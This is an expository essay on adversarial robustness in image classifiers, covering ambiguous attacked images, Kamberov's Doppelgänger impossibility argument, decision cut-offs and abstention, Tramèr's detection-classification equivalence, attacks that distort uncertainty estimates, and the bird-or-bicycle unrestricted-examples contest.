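In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes to handwritten digits that altered which digit people saw, but robust models kept their original answers. Some of these models came with a correct proof that no change of that size could alter their output, so they were guaranteed to give the wrong answer on these pictures. The study also found that defences against ordinary attacks made models worse at recognising real changes of digit.

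The theorem about r-separated classes has the same weakness. For the sampled CIFAR-10 pictures, it guarantees that some classifier can keep its answer under any change of up to 27 steps. But people change their answer on some pictures after a change of only 8 steps. To get perfect robust accuracy on Bartoldson and colleagues' attacked pictures, a classifier would have to give the original label, which is now wrong, to the roughly 284 that clearly look like something else.

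This also casts some doubt on the network's 7,371 successes. Nobody asked people to label those attacked pictures. If some no longer look like their original class, the network was too stable on them, and the benchmark counted its errors as successes. There may be few such errors, since an attack that made a horse look like a dog would often have changed the network's answer too. But an evaluation that shows people only a model's failures can only identify the excusable ones. To find cases where the model was too stable, people would also have to label the pictures counted as successes.

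Adversarial training may encourage this fault. Bartoldson and colleagues found that even the weaker attack used in training could turn their horse into a picture that people might take for either a horse or a dog. The picture keeps its horse label in training, which pushes the network towards certainty when a calibrated model would give each class about 50%. They describe this evidence as preliminary and suggest removing invalid pictures from training as well as from testing.

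### When no classifier can be stable

All these results use a pixel distance, which is a poor guide to what people notice. In *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, Kamberov instead asks whether a person can tell two inputs apart. If not, the inputs are Doppelgängers. A classifier is robust in this sense if it always gives Doppelgängers the same label.

For some problems no such classifier exists, because a person may be unable to distinguish A from B, or B from C, and still see the difference between A and C. Suppose a chain of inputs, each indistinguishable from the next, connects an input that a classifier labels "cat" with one that it labels "dog". The label has to change somewhere along the chain, and the two inputs on either side of that change are Doppelgängers with different labels. If such chains connect all possible inputs, every classifier that uses at least two labels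 has this fault.

Suppose, for example, that people cannot see a brightness difference of less than 2%, and a classifier has to sort lights with brightness from 10 to 100 into "dim" and "bright". A chain of 117 steps, each too small to see, leads from the darkest light to the brightest. Wherever the classifier draws the line, it separates two lights that look identical, and better training can only move the line.

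In Kamberov's analysis, inputs connected by chains form a group. A robust classifier must give every input in a group the same label, so it can use no more labels than there are groups. If the problem calls for more labels, Kamberov says it is not well defined, because the classes themselves are ambiguous.

Photographs would fail this test if every possible array of pixel values counted as an input. Changing one colour value by one step is surely invisible, and at most 783,360 such changes turn any CIFAR-10 picture into any other. This does not contradict Yang and colleagues' theorem, because most of the pictures along the way are mixtures that no camera would produce. A classifier whose boundary runs only through those mixtures gives different labels to Doppelgängers there without being fragile on any real photograph.

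Kamberov's measure of vulnerability weights each input by how often it occurs. An attack can fool a classifier on at most the share of inputs that have a Doppelgänger with a different label, and this share can be close to zero even when perfect robustness is impossible. The theorem therefore shows that ambiguity can make some fragility unavoidable, but the amount depends on how many real inputs lie near the boundary, which the other studies tried to measure.

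For well-defined problems, Kamberov proves nearly the opposite. If every input has enough Doppelgängers and the classifier is accurate enough on every class, each of its mistakes has a Doppelgänger that it labels differently. Robustness can then improve only if accuracy does, so there can be no trade-off between them. But the required accuracy is extreme. If the largest class makes up a tenth of all inputs and an input's Doppelgängers can be as rare as one in a million inputs, the classifier must correctly classify more than 99.999% of the inputs in every class. No CIFAR-10 network comes near that, so the result does not explain the errors of present networks.

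The impossibility result also applies only to labels. In the brightness example, a model could lower its probability of "dim" from 1 to 0 in 117 equal steps of less than one percentage point each. Its label would still change between two lights that look the same, but its probabilities for them would be almost identical.

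## What changes when an adversary chooses the input

Calibration is measured over a population of inputs. If a calibrated model assigns "cat" a probability of 55% on each of a thousand pictures from its usual inputs, about 550 of them show cats and the rest show dogs. Someone who wants dogs labelled as cats can send only the dog pictures. The model is then wrong every time, although it gives the same probabilities as before.

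The example with two overlapping normal distributions shows how little effort this takes. Suppose the positive label means "accept", and an attacker wants the classifier to accept negative inputs. The Bayes-optimal classifier already accepts 15.9% of them, so an attacker who draws negative inputs at random and keeps the successes needs about six attempts, without altering any inputs. If the attacker can also shift each input by up to 0.5, the share rises to 30.9% and the number of attempts falls to about three. No model has better probabilities than this one, so its fragility is not a flaw in how it represents uncertainty, but it may still harm whoever relies on the labels. They can reduce the harm by changing how the system turns probabilities into decisions.

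### Costs move the fragile band

Suppose a wrong acceptance does ten times as much harm as a wrong refusal, and let p be the probability that an input deserves acceptance. The expected harm is 10(1 − p) from accepting the input and p from refusing it, so accepting is better only if p is above 10/11, or about 0.91.

| Cut-off for accepting | 1/2 | 10/11 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision boundary | 0 | 1.15 |
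| η of inputs that are fragile at radius 0.5 | 0.27 to 0.73 | 0.79 to 0.96 |
| Share of all inputs that are fragile | 24.2% | 21.2% |
| Negative inputs accepted | 15.9% | 1.6% |
| Negative inputs accepted under attack | 30.9% | 4.9% |
| Positive inputs refused, no attack | 15.9% | 56.0% |

The fragile band is almost as large as before, but it now contains different inputs. Well-informed people would be about 91% sure of the inputs nearest the boundary. The input with η = 0.55, which was fragile under the old rule, is now 1.05 from the boundary, so an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can't stop the classifier from refusing it.

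The calibration argument still holds in a more general form, because a model with pointwise calibration is fragile wherever η crosses the cut-off within the attacker's radius. These fragile inputs are the ambiguous ones only when the cut-off is 1/2. Anyone who excuses a changed decision because people find the input hard therefore also has to show that the system uses a cut-off of 1/2.

Whether calibration and robustness are separate also depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 10/11, temperature scaling can change decisions. A temperature of 2 moves the boundary from 1.15 to 2.30, so the classifier refuses 90% of the positive inputs.

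Preparing for the attack raises the boundary again. If every negative input arrives shifted up by 0.5 and the positive ones arrive unaltered, the boundary with the lowest expected loss is 1.79. Only 1.1% of the negative inputs then get through, but the classifier also refuses 78% of the positive ones, which come from honest senders.

### Declining to answer

A model can also abstain, giving neither label. If the classifier in the example abstains when its confidence is below 90%, it gives no label wherever |x| is less than 1.10, which covers about 52% of inputs. An attacker must then change x by about 2.2 to turn a "yes" into a "no".

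| | Always answers | Abstains below 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 84.1% | 46.1% |
| No answer | 0% | 52.1% |
| Wrong | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Wrong under attack at radius 0.5 | 30.9% | 5.5% |
| Output can change at radius 0.5 | 24.2% | 43.1% |

Abstention greatly reduces wrong answers, with and without an attack, but it makes the output less stable because it replaces the single boundary with two, one at each edge of the region without answers, and more inputs lie close to them. An attacker can also push 18.6% of all inputs from a right answer to no answer. Whether abstention is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a missing answer, such as the time a person has to spend reviewing the input.

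Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, tested abstention on CIFAR-10. Their simpler method uses an adversarially trained network and abstains on every input whose margin is at most γ. They define a signed margin, which is negative when the network's answer is wrong, and prove that the error under attack is at most the share of inputs with a signed margin below ε − γ. In the example with two normal distributions, where γ is 1.10 and ε is 0.5, the bound is 5.5%, which equals the exact value in the table.

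Estimating margins means running an attack on every picture the network receives, so Laidlaw and Feizi also trained networks with "abstain" as an extra class. One version of the training loss on attacked pictures is −log(p_y + p_a), where p_y is the probability of the true label and p_a the probability of abstaining, so the network can reduce the loss by raising either. Their attacks, at a radius of 8/255, counted as successful only if the network chose a wrong label without abstaining.

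| Network | Right | Abstains | Wrong | Wrong under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstains | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| Abstains at margins up to 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| Abstains at margins up to 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
| Learned abstention, moderate | 68.2% | 30.0% | 1.8% | 35.8% |
| Learned abstention, strict | 52.8% | 46.5% | 0.8% | 12.1% |

The moderate network mislabels only 1.8% of untouched pictures, but an attacker can make it mislabel 35.8%, so a test on ordinary pictures would make it look far safer than it is. The strict network does much better under attack, but it answers only about half of the untouched pictures. Better training has since achieved a lower error rate under attack than the moderate network did by abstaining. The top network on the RobustBench leaderboard never abstains, and it mislabels 26.29% of pictures under a stronger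 set of attacks.

Most of these abstentions can't be due to ambiguity. The pictures that divided annotators most make up under 9% of the test set, so at least 21 of the moderate network's 30 percentage points must come from other pictures. Abstaining only where people disagree improves robustness much less, raising robust accuracy by less than a percentage point in Zhang and Evans's test.

### Detecting attacks instead

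Ideally, a model would answer every ordinary input and abstain only on altered ones. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that this goal is closely tied to ordinary robustness. Suppose a detector handles attacks of size ε on a picture. It labels the untouched picture correctly, and it gives every altered version either the right label or no label. One can then build a classifier that withstands attacks of size ε/2 on the same picture, without any abstention:

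1. Run the detector on the input, and if it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it gives none, search all inputs within ε/2 for one that it does label, and use that label instead.

The attacker has moved the picture by at most ε/2, so the search covers the original and always finds something. Whatever it finds is within ε of the original, so its label must be right. Tramèr also proves a converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε.

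In the example with two normal distributions, a classifier that abstains within 0.5 of the boundary handles attacks of size 1 on 69.1% of inputs. The classifier that always answers handles attacks of size 0.5 on the same 69.1%.

For a neural network, the search in the second step could take impossibly long, so the theorem does not rule out a practical detector that outperforms every practical classifier. Tramèr still uses the theorem to test whether a detector's reported robustness is plausible, because nobody knew how to turn extra computation in that step into robustness. One published CIFAR-10 detector had a reported accuracy of 75% against L2 attacks of size 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against attacks of size 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far better than any known. Most of their evaluations had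 used only attacks that did not adapt to the detector, and later attacks broke many of the detectors.

Results from methods with mathematical guarantees closely match the theorem. A certified detector had 37% robust accuracy at 8/255, and a certified classifier had 39% at 4/255.

Tramèr counts an abstention on an unaltered input as a failure, whereas Laidlaw and Feizi do not count it in their error under attack. By Tramèr's measure, the example classifier that abstains below 90% confidence fails on 53.9% of inputs, although this figure stays the same for every attack up to size 2.2. This measure is harsh on ambiguous inputs, since abstaining may be the best response to even odds. It is fair on clear pictures, where the theorem suggests that the option to abstain about doubles the attack radius a classifier can withstand.

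### Attacks on the uncertainty itself

Abstention relies on the model's confidence, which an attacker can change without changing any predicted label. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) moved images the model classified correctly towards the decision boundary and images it misclassified away from it. If a step changed the predicted label, they halved the step and tried again.

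One attack targeted a CIFAR-10 network designed to abstain, which answered about 78% of the test pictures. Changing each colour value by at most 0.005, or about 1.3 steps out of 255, raised the error rate on the answered pictures from 0.67% to 8.29%, while accuracy over all pictures stayed at 93.54%. Errors on answered pictures then made up about 6.5% of the whole test set (8.29% of 78%). This matches the network's overall error rate, so the attack had moved nearly every mistake into the answered group.

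Galil and El-Yaniv describe a lender that grants loans only when its model is very confident that the applicant will repay. An attacker could raise the model's confidence in applicants who will default, and a lender that monitored only accuracy would not notice the attack. The attack requires the true labels or a good substitute for them, which limits its large-scale use.

Pointwise calibration does not prevent such an attack, but it can limit the damage. In the example with two normal distributions, changing the input by 0.5 moves the log-odds by exactly 1. This can lower the confidence in a right answer from 90% to 77%, or raise the confidence in a wrong one from 90% to 96%. The outputs of ordinary networks can change much more in response to much smaller input changes. Obadinma raised a ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.052 to 0.606 without changing any label, using only the network's outputs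 and typically about 40 queries per picture.

Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it. If a system passes uncertain inputs to people, an attacker could overload them by making it uncertain about easy cases. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) shows that someone can also deliberately make a model uncertain about a particular group of users, and so deny them service, while the model's overall performance stays high. The paper proposes a verifiable audit to check that abstentions reflect real uncertainty.

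Adversarial training appears to offer some protection. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, attacked 23 robust models from RobustBench in both directions. They measured the uncertainty span, the difference between the highest and lowest entropy that an attacker can produce for a picture:

span = H(prediction after raising uncertainty) − H(prediction after lowering it)

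With ten classes, entropy can be at most 2.30. At 8/255, the average span was between 0.34 and 0.92 for 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models. Ledda and colleagues consider the result for the other model unreliable because its design interferes with this kind of attack.

They explain the protection with a two-class model of adversarial training. If z is the true probability of a class and β is the amount by which an attacker can still shift the output, the best output for the model is

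α = z − β(2z − 1)

With β = 0.1, a true probability of 0.99 becomes an output of 0.89, while 0.55 becomes 0.54. Training therefore lowers confidence mainly on clear inputs. An attacker must then move the output further to make the model overconfident, and robustness to label changes also makes it harder to move the output to even odds. The derivation assumes that training reaches an ideal equilibrium, which may not happen in practice.

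A small span alone doesn't make a model good, since a model that gives the same probabilities for every picture has a span of zero. Among the 14 CIFAR-10 models, the one with the smallest span was underconfident by 39 percentage points on untouched pictures.

There is also little evidence comparing robust models with undefended ones. In the published version, Ledda and colleagues compare two networks that label every pixel of a photograph. The average span was 2.64 for the undefended network and 0.25 for the robust one, out of a maximum of about 3.04. But the networks have different architectures, so adversarial training may not account for the whole difference.

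Galil and El-Yaniv, by contrast, found that standard adversarial training did not significantly protect against their attack. The two results may be compatible because abstention depends on how inputs rank by confidence, and an attacker who knows which answers are wrong can disrupt that ranking with moderate shifts in confidence.

In another experiment, Ledda and colleagues used entropy to separate pictures of familiar classes from pictures of classes the model had never seen, and attacked only the unfamiliar ones. Adversarial training limits these attacks but does not stop them. For five robust models, the AUROC fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68. For a sixth, it fell from 0.84 to 0.35, so that model was usually more certain about the unfamiliar pictures than about the familiar ones.

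### Counting only confident errors on clear images

Robust accuracy counts every changed answer equally as a failure, whether the image is clear or ambiguous. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) instead proposed a contest in which each defending model labels images as a bird or a bicycle, and may abstain. Attackers have full access to the model and can submit any image, however far it is from an existing photograph. A single confident error on an unambiguous image defeats the model, and the first model to go undefeated for 90 days wins the main prize.

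At least three people judge each submitted image. An image counts only if every judge is certain that it shows one of the two objects and not the other, and expects everyone else to agree. The object must also be real, complete and unobstructed, and fill at least half of the image. A defender who thinks an accepted image is ambiguous can appeal to a review board. To stop models from abstaining on everything, the rules require them to classify 80% of a private set of clean images correctly.

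These rules don't assume that a small change leaves the label intact, because people judge the image the model receives. They also exclude failures caused by ambiguity, so they would count a confident mistake on a clear image of a cat but not a changed answer on a blurred one. Bartoldson and colleagues separated failures in a similar way after the fact, but with a looser rule. Requiring unanimity would probably have left fewer than their 1,902 valid failures.

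The contest measures only one of the two kinds of failure. A model that gives 99% to "bird" on an image that divides people evenly isn't penalized, although its probability is badly wrong. Measuring that failure would require a second test that compares the model's probabilities with the votes of a larger group on the images that the judges reject as ambiguous. The rules also let a model abstain on every attacked image, so the contest doesn't measure the harm from an attack that only makes the model abstain.

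Attackers can also exploit the judges' uncertainty. If each of three judges independently had a 50% chance of calling a doubtful image clear, one such image in eight would pass all three. The proposal allows a team ten submissions a day, so the chance that at least one of ten similar images passes is about 74%. Brown and colleagues expect attackers to resubmit variations of rejected images, which makes the appeals process essential.
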